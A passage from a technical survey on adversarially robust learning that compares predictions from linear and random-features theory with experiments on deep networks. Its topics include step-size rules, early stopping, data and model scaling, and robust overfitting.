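At ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the solution is q = 0.67, with λ′ = 0.67 and c = 0.60. The squared length is 0.36 for the average weights and 0.64 for the actual weights. With a constant learning rate, only the individual components of the weights converge to the ridge solution, though Sabelli describes SGD as converging to it. The small deviations in d directions add up and raise the adversarial risk from its minimum of 1.76 to 2.36.

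A higher learning rate also weakens the limiting penalty, from 0.93 for very small γ to 0.67 at γ = 0.5, since noise lengthens the weights and raises q. As γ goes to zero, the limit becomes the population optimum. Without noise in the outputs, isotropic inputs then have the limiting penalty

λ′ = ε(ε − k) / (1 − kε)

for budgets between the two thresholds of 0.798 and 1.253. A budget of 1, for example, gives a penalty of 1 and halves the true weights.

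Sabelli proves that q stays between two positive bounds but assumes that it converges, as it did in every simulation shown. For noise-free outputs, the fixed point is unique if ε is below about 109 times the square root of the smallest positive input variance. Few values of ε of practical interest exceed this bound unless some input directions have very little variance.

### Why a constant learning rate cannot make steady progress

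Let θ\* be the weights with the lowest adversarial risk, g the gradient of half the adversarial risk, and v̄ the average input variance. The squared distance to θ\* changes at the rate

−2γ⟨θ − θ\*, g⟩ + γ²v̄A.

The first term is progress toward the optimum, and the second is noise from sampling.

In ordinary least squares without output noise, ⟨θ − θ\*, g⟩ and A both equal the standard risk. Progress and noise therefore shrink together as the weights approach θ₀, and any learning rate below 2/v̄ reduces the distance to θ₀ throughout training.

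Under attack, the progress term still goes to zero at the optimum, but the noise term does not, because the adversarial risk there is positive. For any constant γ > 0, the weights therefore drift away again once they are close enough to θ\*. This happens even when the outputs are noise-free and the budget is small enough that θ₀ is optimal, because each attacked point still has a residual of about ε‖θ₀‖₂, so SGD keeps updating the weights. Output noise has the same effect in ordinary training.

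### Polyak step size and exact line search

Since a constant rate cannot work throughout, Sabelli compares two rules that choose a new rate at every step. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the optimum as much as possible. From the formula above, it is

γ = ⟨θ − θ\*, g⟩ / (v̄A),

which goes to zero as the weights approach θ\*. Exact line search instead reduces the adversarial risk as much as possible. Both rules are idealized, since they require knowledge of the true weights and the data distribution.

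*The High Line* (Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues, 2024) shows that line search, which chooses the step size that reduces the risk most at each step, can be a poor strategy for ordinary least squares. Without output noise, the Polyak step size is constant at 1/v̄, where v̄ is the average input variance. When the input variances are all positive, the line search step size settles at a value of order v_min/m₂, where v_min is the smallest variance and m₂ is the average squared variance. If half the directions have variance 1.99 and the other half 0.01, the Polyak step size is 1 and the line search step size is of order 0.005. Late in training, most of the remaining error lies in the low-variance directions, where progress barely lowers the risk. Line search takes small steps because a large one would add noise in the high-variance directions and immediately raise the risk.

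Attacks reduce this problem. In Sabelli's formula for adversarial least squares, the ratio of the line search rate to the Polyak step size is a product of two factors. If the average variance is 1, the factor for unequal variances is

(v_rem + λ′) / (m₂ + λ′),

where v_rem is the average variance of the directions that still contain error, weighted by their share of it. With v_rem = 0.1 and m₂ = 5.25, this is 0.02 for λ′ = 0, 0.18 for λ′ = 1 and 0.66 for λ′ = 10. The other factor reflects the difference between the current effective penalty and its value at the optimum, and it can differ from 1 even for isotropic inputs.

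Simulations in 800 dimensions agreed with this. The two rules performed similarly when m₂ was 1.12. When m₂ was 5.25, line search could be much slower, but less so at larger attack budgets. The formula compares the rules only at the same point in training, so it can't be used to work out how much longer one takes overall. Sabelli proves the main theorem for learning rates fixed in advance and uses simulations to support applying it to these two rules.

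### Early stopping without adversarial training

A learner can also get nearly optimal weights for ℓ2 attacks by training without attacks and stopping early. Dohmatob and Scetbon proved this in a different setting from Sabelli's. Their learner has unlimited data and follows the exact gradient of the standard risk, so there is no sampling noise. It faces attacks only at test time, and if it trains for too long, it ends at θ₀.

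With very small steps from zero, the weights at time t are

θ(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))θ₀,

where t now measures the total length of the gradient steps, not samples per dimension. Gradient descent thus keeps a share 1 − exp(−vt) of the true weight in a direction with variance v, whereas ridge regression keeps v/(v + λ). In the earlier example with variances 4 and ¼, the robust optimum at ε ≈ 1.35 keeps 80 percent of one weight and 20 percent of the other. Gradient descent that stops when it has learned 80 percent of the first weight has learned only 10 percent of the second. With isotropic inputs, all weights grow at the same rate, so the path passes exactly through the optimum.

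Early stopping can fail when attacks can change some features more than others. Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example with two uncorrelated features of unit variance, true weights (1/√m, 1), and attacks that satisfy Δ₁²/m + mΔ₂² ≤ ε². For large m, the first feature matters little and is easy to attack. Gradient descent learns both features at the same rate, so at m = 100 and ε = 1 its adversarial risk never falls below 0.91. Ignoring the first feature gives an adversarial risk of 0.036.

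Their remedy is to rescale the data so that gradient descent learns the well-protected feature faster, in this case m² times as fast as the other. The right transformation is hard to find for general attacks. They therefore also extend the two-stage estimator of Xing and colleagues to any attack norm. The second stage minimizes

( √((θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀)) + ε‖θ‖∗ )²

with estimates of θ₀ and Σ in place of the true values. This gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.12 of the optimum, apart from estimation error.

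### Fresh samples, ℓ2 attacks and a single weighted sum

Sabelli's theory requires a new sample at every step. A model that never sees a point twice cannot gradually memorize it, so the learning curves do not describe robust overfitting, which appears when training passes over the same data many times.

The equations are restricted to ℓ2 attacks because they track quantities that are quadratic in the weights, like ‖θ‖₂². An ℓ∞ attack depends on ‖θ‖₁, which these quantities do not determine, since a sparse and a dense weight vector can have the same ℓ2 norm but very different ℓ1 norms.

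The theory covers single-index models, in which the prediction depends on the input only through one weighted sum. These include linear and logistic regression but not networks with trainable hidden layers. The theory also assumes Gaussian inputs, or a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and an attacker who finds the exact worst perturbation at every step.

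## Deep networks: predictions about data and perturbation budget

Researchers can test several of the linear theory's predictions on deep networks, at least for the direction of an effect. Its size is harder to test because the formulas depend on a sample ratio, a signal strength and a noise level, which are unknown for real images. For example, CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. This gives about 16 samples per dimension, but neighboring pixels are so similar that the effective dimension is much lower.

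### Attack strength

Researchers usually search for the worst attack on a deep network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and keeps it within the budget. A short search can miss the worst perturbation and make a network look more robust than it is. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports these accuracies on ImageNet:

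| Training images | Standard accuracy | Under 10 attack steps | Under 2,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and clean | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Under the short attack, adding clean images seems to improve both accuracies. The long attack reveals a steep tradeoff.

Early results are therefore hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), replacing 4 of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial ones raised accuracy under attack from 29.7 to 65.8 percent at the largest perturbation budget, while standard accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. But the attacks used in training and testing both took only one step, so this does not show that a network can become robust to stronger attacks without losing standard accuracy.

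### Standard accuracy with few and many samples

In linear regression, a moderate training budget lowers the standard risk when data are scarce and raises it when they are plentiful. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this pattern in networks trained on growing subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a part of ImageNet. With few samples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. With more samples, it reduced standard accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with their later theory, which therefore explained a known effect rather than predicting a new one.

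On the full CIFAR-10 training set, standard accuracy fell from 92.2 percent to 89.6, 86.5 and 79.6 percent at ℓ∞ training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On MNIST, it fell from 99.3 to 97.4 percent at a budget of 0.3 but did not fall at a budget of 0.1.

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training on MNIST helped most with few samples. With more samples, its advantage shrank to zero but did not become negative. They attribute the drop that Tsipras and colleagues saw to poor starting weights, which kept adversarial training from converging.

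The CIFAR-10 experiments used between one fortieth of the training set and all of it, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy, but by less as the training set grew. With only about 100 images, adversarial training sometimes gave slightly better standard accuracy, though both kinds of network did badly. In the linear theory, the harm instead grows with more data.

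Raghunathan and colleagues offer an explanation that a linear model cannot capture. In their example, the output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly off one. With few training points, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is nearly correct on most inputs. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the resulting function does poorly on steps that contain no training points. Once the training set covers every step, adversarial training does better than ordinary training.

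When the true function is flat, the robust function is also the simple one, and adversarial training helps by averaging out noise. This case is closer to the linear theory, where adversarial training shrinks the weights.

The theory predicts the correct direction for small data sets on MNIST and for the full CIFAR-10 set, but the wrong trend on CIFAR-10 over most of the tested range. The two groups used different network architectures, which may explain some of their disagreement. Image training also often adds shifted or mirrored copies of each image, which increases the effective sample size by an unknown amount.

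### Extra data

As the number of samples per dimension grows, the linear tradeoff curve approaches the Pareto frontier. The first strong evidence from networks also came before the theory. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues used unlabeled images in a method called robust self-training. The method trains an ordinary network on the labeled images, uses it to label the unlabeled ones, and then trains a robust network on both sets.

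Later work used generated images instead. Sven Gowal and colleagues in 2021 and Zekai Wang and colleagues in 2023 took them from generative models trained on CIFAR-10's own training images. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 are:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| With unlabeled images (2019) | 89.7% | 62.5% |
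| With generated images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With generated images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first three rows come from Raghunathan and colleagues, who also report that the adversarially trained network in the second row correctly classified every attacked training image. Its 45.8 percent robust accuracy on test images therefore reflects poor generalization, which more data should improve.

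The results change in the direction the theory predicts, but the table does not isolate the effect of data. Carmon and colleagues also changed the training loss, and the two later groups used larger networks. The attacks also differ, with stronger ones used for the last two rows. Generated images are not new independent samples either, because the generative model's only information about CIFAR-10 comes from the same 50,000 images. Their benefit may be more like that of a good regularizer than that of a higher sample ratio.

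The choice of added images also matters. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) varied the number of atypical images in the training set, meaning images unlike most others in their class. On CIFAR-100, including all the atypical images lowered accuracy on typical test images by about 7 points without an attack and 8 points under attack. The losses were smaller on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The linear theory has no counterpart to this effect because it assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution.

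More data can improve an adversarially trained model while widening the gap between its accuracy on clean inputs and that of a standard model. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate their CIFAR-10 curves to conclude that enough data would eliminate the loss of standard accuracy. The linear results give reason to doubt this extrapolation, since the gap may not keep moving in the same direction as data is added.

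### Training budgets above the test budget

Taheri and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, the best training budget is typically larger than the test budget, especially when data are scarce. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had earlier found in network experiments that robust error rises sharply when the training budget is below the test budget, which supports part of this result.

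Mixing clean images into training also weakens the training attack on average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues obtained 41.9 percent robust accuracy when training only on adversarial images and 37.6 percent when half the images were clean. These experiments suggest that the training attack should not be too weak, but they do not show that it should be stronger than the test attack.

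In a later paper, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) reach the opposite conclusion for "directed" attacks, which concentrate their budget on the part of the input that identifies the class. In their linear model, the first coordinate is +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and all others are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate. They prove that, with fewer samples than dimensions, the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with the training budget, so the best training budget is zero. The same holds for small ℓ1 attacks.

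For unit-variance noise and a small sample ratio δ, the robust error is approximately

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / √(1/δ − 1) ).

In one simulation with r = 12, 50 samples and 1,000 dimensions, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2 percent at a test budget of 4.5. Adversarial training raises this error to 15 percent with a training budget of 3 and to 30 percent with a training budget of 4.5.

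This happens because the adversarial loss penalizes only the weight on the first coordinate. When data are scarce, the classifier can separate the training points by fitting noise in the other coordinates, so training shifts weight to them. In the proportional limit, this stops at two samples per dimension, where noise alone can no longer separate random labels. Above that ratio, every training budget below r/2 gives the true direction. Under the ℓ∞ attacks that Taheri and colleagues study, however, the penalty also removes weights that mostly contain noise, so a larger budget can help.

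Clarysse and colleagues found similar behavior in networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, under attacks that black out a 2 × 2 patch of the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets and a lower one on large subsets. They report the same effect for other visible changes, such as darkening and motion blur.

The prediction therefore depends on the type of attack. When data is scarce, the best training budget can be larger for some attacks and zero for others. For the small pixel changes in most benchmarks, the evidence from networks supports a training budget at least as large as the test budget. Testing whether a larger one is better requires experiments that vary the two budgets separately.

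### Whether a tradeoff remains with unlimited data

For most linear problems, the predictor with the lowest standard risk is not the most robust one, even with unlimited data. Exceptions include noise-free regression with small ℓ2 budgets. Before the exact theory, Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a classification problem with a severe conflict between standard and robust accuracy. One feature matches the label 95 percent of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but an ℓ∞ attack of twice their mean reverses their correlation with the label. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99 percent then has a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a standard and robust accuracy of 95 percent.

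They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. This resembles the soft-thresholding in the linear theory, but it doesn't show that deep networks face the same conflict.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. If all possible images were separated this widely, a classifier could label every image correctly under every allowed attack, and the observed tradeoff between accuracy and robustness would be a failure of training methods.

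However, distances between training images are weak evidence of how far apart the classes are, because in high dimensions almost all pairs of points are far apart whether or not the classes overlap. For example, in a sample of 50,000 points from two Gaussian classes with 3,072 dimensions, unit-variance noise and a mean vector of length 1, the closest pair from opposite classes still differs by about 3.8 in some coordinate. That is more than 400 times an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/√d. Yet the classes overlap so much that no classifier exceeds 84.1 percent standard accuracy, and the most robust classifier has a standard accuracy of only 83.0 percent.

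The benchmark figures do not settle the question either. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) cites losses of standard accuracy of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15 percent on ImageNet. In the table above, the basic adversarially trained network is 8 points below the ordinary network, and the 2023 network is only 2 points below it. But the ordinary network is smaller than the 2023 network and was trained without generated images, so a fairer comparison could show a larger loss. The decrease is consistent both with a loss that eventually disappears and with a small permanent tradeoff. The 23-point gap between the 2023 network's own standard and robust accuracies does not measure the tradeoff, since it also includes errors from limited data and imperfect training.

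### Linear transformers

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a tradeoff persists for a model that falls between linear classifiers and deep networks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can infer a new task from labeled examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. A linear transformer leaves out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weight their inputs.

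Each of Kumano's tasks has two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ, rotated in a random direction. The transformer sees clean labeled examples and then classifies a new point, which an attacker may perturb within an ℓ2 budget. Its output is linear in that point, so the worst attack has a closed form. But it computes the weights it applies to the point from the labeled examples, using a nonlinear function learned in training.

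With unlimited training tasks and examples, and apart from the rotation, ordinary training leads to weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Adversarial training leads to

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε_train.

τ limits how much weight a feature can get just because its variance is low. If μ has components along directions with different variances, the two weight vectors point in different directions and adversarial training permanently loses standard accuracy, but it loses none if all these variances are equal. The proof assumes that the transformer has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among these directions, and that the perturbation budget is smaller than the length of μ.

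Kumano simulated this with 100 dimensions, ten of them informative, and a perturbation budget of 0.8. The last row of the table follows from the formulas for the means and variances in the simulation. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Labeled examples per task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6%, 63.5% | 84.8%, 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0%, 45.1% | 93.6%, 76.6% |
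| 1,000 | 98.4%, 45.1% | 94.0%, 77.6% |
| Unlimited | 99.3%, 5.4% | 94.3%, 77.8% |

The adversarially trained model is close to its limit at 1,000 examples. The ordinary model is close to its limit in standard accuracy but not in robust accuracy, which varied widely between runs. Adversarial training barely changes standard accuracy with ten examples and lowers it by 4 to 5 points with 100 or more. Linear regression predicts this trend, which did not appear on CIFAR-10. However, adversarial training brought no clear gain with ten examples.

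Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax on pairs of image classes not used in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 percent. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8 to 62.4 percent. The attacks changed principal components of the images instead of pixels, and standard and adversarial training used different starting weights and learning rates. Because the data were limited, these experiments cannot show whether the loss in standard accuracy is permanent. A permanent tradeoff has been proved for linear transformers on Gaussian data, but the question remains open for deep networks on images.

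## Deep networks: predictions about model size and overfitting

In the random features theory, adding features eventually raises robust error unless training includes enough regularization. In experiments on deep networks, however, larger adversarially trained networks are usually more robust, although some of the gain from extra width depends on tuning. The theory agrees better with experiments on overfitting. As it predicts, training a deep network until it fits its data closely often makes the network less robust.

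### Width and perturbation stability

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates two requirements for robust accuracy: the network must label a test image correctly, and no allowed attack may change that label. The paper defines perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed attack, whether or not that label is correct.

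Their training objective is

clean loss + λ · (largest increase in the loss that an attack can cause).

Here λ is not a penalty on the weights. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and larger values favor stability. Most of their experiments use TRADES, a variant in which the last term measures how much an attack changes the predicted class probabilities. They trained 34-layer WideResNets, image networks whose width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack, the results were:

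| Width factor | λ | Standard accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, which earlier researchers had tuned on a smaller network, stability falls as width increases, and raising the width factor from 5 to 10 does not improve robust accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, the same change lowers robust accuracy from 50.9 to 50.1 percent, but at λ = 2 it raises robust accuracy from 54.1 to 55.8 percent. Wider networks therefore need a larger λ. At its best λ, each TRADES network has a stability of about 72 percent, so the remaining advantage of the wider networks comes from their higher standard accuracy.

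Hassani and Javanmard cite these findings as consistent with their theory, but the agreement is only partial. In their theory, very wide random features models trained adversarially also predict clean data badly. The wider TRADES networks, however, had higher standard accuracy at every λ. Even at λ = 6, the widest network's robust accuracy was more than six points higher than the narrowest's.

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the decline in stability. They prove that, for networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(width · depth). This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the slope grows with width. Their measurements are better evidence of that, since wider networks had steeper losses near the training images during training.

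### Larger networks and more data

Aleksander Madry and colleagues argued in 2018 that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary, and hence a larger network. Wu and colleagues report that when Madry's group switched to a WideResNet with a width factor of 10 on CIFAR-10, both standard and robust accuracy improved significantly.

Later experiments varied width while keeping the training set fixed. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained 28-layer WideResNets with width factors of up to 20 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the robust error at the end of training from 51.4 to 48.8 percent. The lowest robust error during training also fell, from 43.2 to 41.8 percent. The largest network has roughly 150 million parameters, or 3,000 for each training image, so greater width still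 lowered robust error in heavily overparameterized networks.

Widening a network brings diminishing returns. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) widened a 28-layer network by a factor of up to 20. Beyond a certain width, its bias on clean images barely fell, and bias made up most of its error. They cite earlier experiments in which deeper networks did better under adversarial training, and suggest, without testing it, that depth may reduce bias more than width does.

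Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and data size separately. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. The test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, closely followed

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

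where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. For high-quality images, the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases.

Using these fits, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 94-layer network with a width factor of 16 on 500 million samples. It reached 93.7 percent standard accuracy and 73.7 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 2023 network mentioned earlier has 267 million parameters and 70.7 percent robust accuracy. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues got 71.6 percent from a network with 79 million parameters by training it on more data. The 2023 network was thus too large for its computing budget. A larger network leaves less computing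 for data, so this comparison does not show that size itself did harm.

Their formula cannot describe larger models doing worse, since A/N^α always falls as N grows. Its close fit suggests that any harm from size was small over the range they tried. But the networks used for the fit were trained on almost every image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize their training data. In the random features model, memorization makes additional features harmful. Rice and colleagues trained on the same images many times, so their experiments test that prediction more directly.

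The scaling formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. Some of the remaining errors may come from the attacked images rather than the network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labeled class. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. As in the linear theory of consistent attacks, the usual measure of robust accuracy includes some attacks that change the correct answer.

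### Why networks and random features may differ

In the width experiments, wider networks were more robust even though the number of training images was held fixed, so larger training sets cannot be the only reason large networks are more robust. More data still accounts for part of the gains in the scaling study.

Regularization is harder to assess because the random features theorem describes the exact minimizer of a loss without a weight penalty, while network training usually includes a small penalty and stops after a set number of passes through the data. Wu and colleagues show that adjusting λ restores the benefit of width, but their λ strengthens the attack term. In the random features model, the attack term pushes the fit into the part of the model that cannot predict new outputs, so strengthening it may not help. Testing the remedy from the theory would require tuning an ordinary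 weight penalty at several widths, with and without early stopping.

Learned features may matter more. A random features model has fixed hidden units and can fit noise using many features that do not help on new data, whereas a deep network can adapt its hidden units to patterns that predict the label. Comparing frozen and trained hidden layers at several widths would isolate this difference, but the experiments above trained all layers.

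It is also unclear which number in a network corresponds to N in the random features model. In Rice and colleagues' widest network, the last layer combines only 1,280 features, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. If N is the number of these features, the network is not overparameterized, and the theory might predict that more width would help.

Finally, the attack budget on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the distances between training images from different classes. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that overparameterized networks can combine almost zero adversarial training error with low robust test error if the classes are well separated, the data are good and the attack is suitably limited. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training produces them. A small budget also does not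 fully resolve the conflict, because even a tiny budget does harm in the random features model once the number of features is large enough. Experiments that vary network width at several attack budgets would show whether class separation matters.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often become less robust during the later part of training, even as their robust error on the training set keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent this. For ℓ∞ attacks, they report these robust errors:

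| Data set | Budget | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, standard error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent, so clean accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training of networks that other researchers had released, and the final error varied by about nine points between epochs (passes through the training set).

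Early stopping recovers most of the robustness lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point without using the test set. A smaller network, ResNet-18, had a robust error of 46.9 percent at the chosen point, compared with 46.7 percent at its best point. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping also matched TRADES, with a robust error of 42.3 percent against the 43.4 percent originally reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress from newer training methods therefore came from stopping training at a good point.

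Early stopping and a ridge penalty have similar effects in the linear theory, but early stopping worked better in these networks. With the best ℓ2 weight penalty, ResNet-18 reached 46.4 percent robust error during training but ended well above 50 percent. Stronger penalties removed the overfitting but made the network worse overall. Cutout, which hides part of each training image, ended at 48.8 percent, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 49.1 percent. Only combining early stopping with additional unlabeled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 40.2 percent.

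Donhauser and colleagues looked for the same effect in data with as little noise as possible, using images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from MNIST. To remove difficult or mislabeled examples, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Robust test accuracy was still significantly higher with early stopping than at the end of training. The description of the experiment mentions only ordinary gradient descent, with attacks at test time, so the experiment supports their noise-free linear theory but does not reproduce the adversarial training of Rice and colleagues.

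Noise seems to contribute to overfitting in adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that an attack can make an image more ambiguous without changing its label. If the attacked image has only a 90 percent probability of belonging to the labeled class, training with full confidence in that label is like training with about 10 percent of the labels wrong.

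In one experiment to test this idea, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then used ordinary training on the altered images. The network overfitted when the attacks were large, but much larger random noise did not cause overfitting. In adversarial training, overfitting disappeared at small attack budgets and weakened when they kept only images that other networks classified confidently.

Their remedy replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and the class probabilities predicted by a previously trained robust network. They choose the mixture using held-out data. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 5.9 points between the best and final networks with ordinary adversarial training, but by only 0.25 points with the new labels. The best robust accuracy also rose, from 47.4 to 49.1 percent. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy with the new labels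 fell by at most about 0.1 points.

These results make label noise a plausible cause of overfitting, but softening the labels does not test that cause alone. It also discourages extreme confidence, which could improve robustness even if every original label were correct. In the linear model of Donhauser and colleagues, overfitting persists when attacks cannot change the correct label, so ambiguous labels are probably one cause among several.

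### Double descent under attack

Networks show double descent in robust error. In the width experiments of Rice and colleagues, the robust error at the end of training peaked at a width factor of about 5 and then fell. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had briefly noted a similar pattern under ℓ2 attacks in 2019. The peak on CIFAR-10 came well before the network was large enough to fit all attacked training images. In linear regression, the peak occurs where the model fits most of its training points, so the two peaks may have different causes.

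The activation function also matters. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that networks with SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, perform as well at a width factor of 4 as ReLU networks do at 15. A theory of the peak in deep networks would therefore have to account for the activation function as well as the number of parameters and the attack budget.

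Longer training can also produce a second descent. When Dong and colleagues trained a network with a width factor of 5 for more than 1,000 epochs, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small network it fell throughout. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double-descent curve in training time. Rice and colleagues, who trained for far fewer epochs, had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate.

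Linear regression and random features both predict that the peak in model size moves toward larger models as the budget grows. Testing this requires varying the width at several budgets, but Rice et al. and Yu et al. varied it only at a budget of 8/255.

Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They fixed the network, varied the budget and measured how much predictions on clean images changed from one training set to another. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, this variance rose and then fell as the budget grew. It peaked close to the budget at which the network could no longer fit almost all attacked training images. If a larger network can fit its data under stronger attacks, its variance should peak at a larger budget, as the linear theory suggests. But bias was larger than variance and rose steadily, so the total error on clean images had no such peak.

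Yu and colleagues found the same variance peak in adversarial logistic regression with 100 samples from two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. The error rates of linear classifiers have no such peak, but they measured the logistic loss, which also depends on the length of the weight vector.

### Predictions and evidence

| Prediction from linear or random features models | Verdict | Evidence from networks |
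|---|---|---|
| With fixed data, robust error eventually rises with model size | Contradicted in the tested range | Robust error on CIFAR-10 still fell between width factors of 10 and 20 |
| Very wide adversarially trained models lose standard accuracy | Contradicted in the tested range | Wider TRADES networks had higher standard accuracy at every λ |
| A suitable weight penalty removes most of the harm from extra width | Untested | Experiments tuned the attack term, or the weight penalty at one network size |
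| Stopping before a close fit lowers robust error | Supported | Early stopping helped on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| A weight penalty works about as well as early stopping | Contradicted on CIFAR-10 | The best ℓ2 penalty still left substantial overfitting |
| Robust overfitting can occur without noise | Supported in a small experiment | Networks with one hidden layer overfitted on filtered MNIST images |
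| Robust error has a double-descent peak in model size | Supported | Robust error peaked at a width factor of about 5 on CIFAR-10 |
| The peak moves to larger models as the budget grows | Untested | Variance at a fixed network size gives indirect support |
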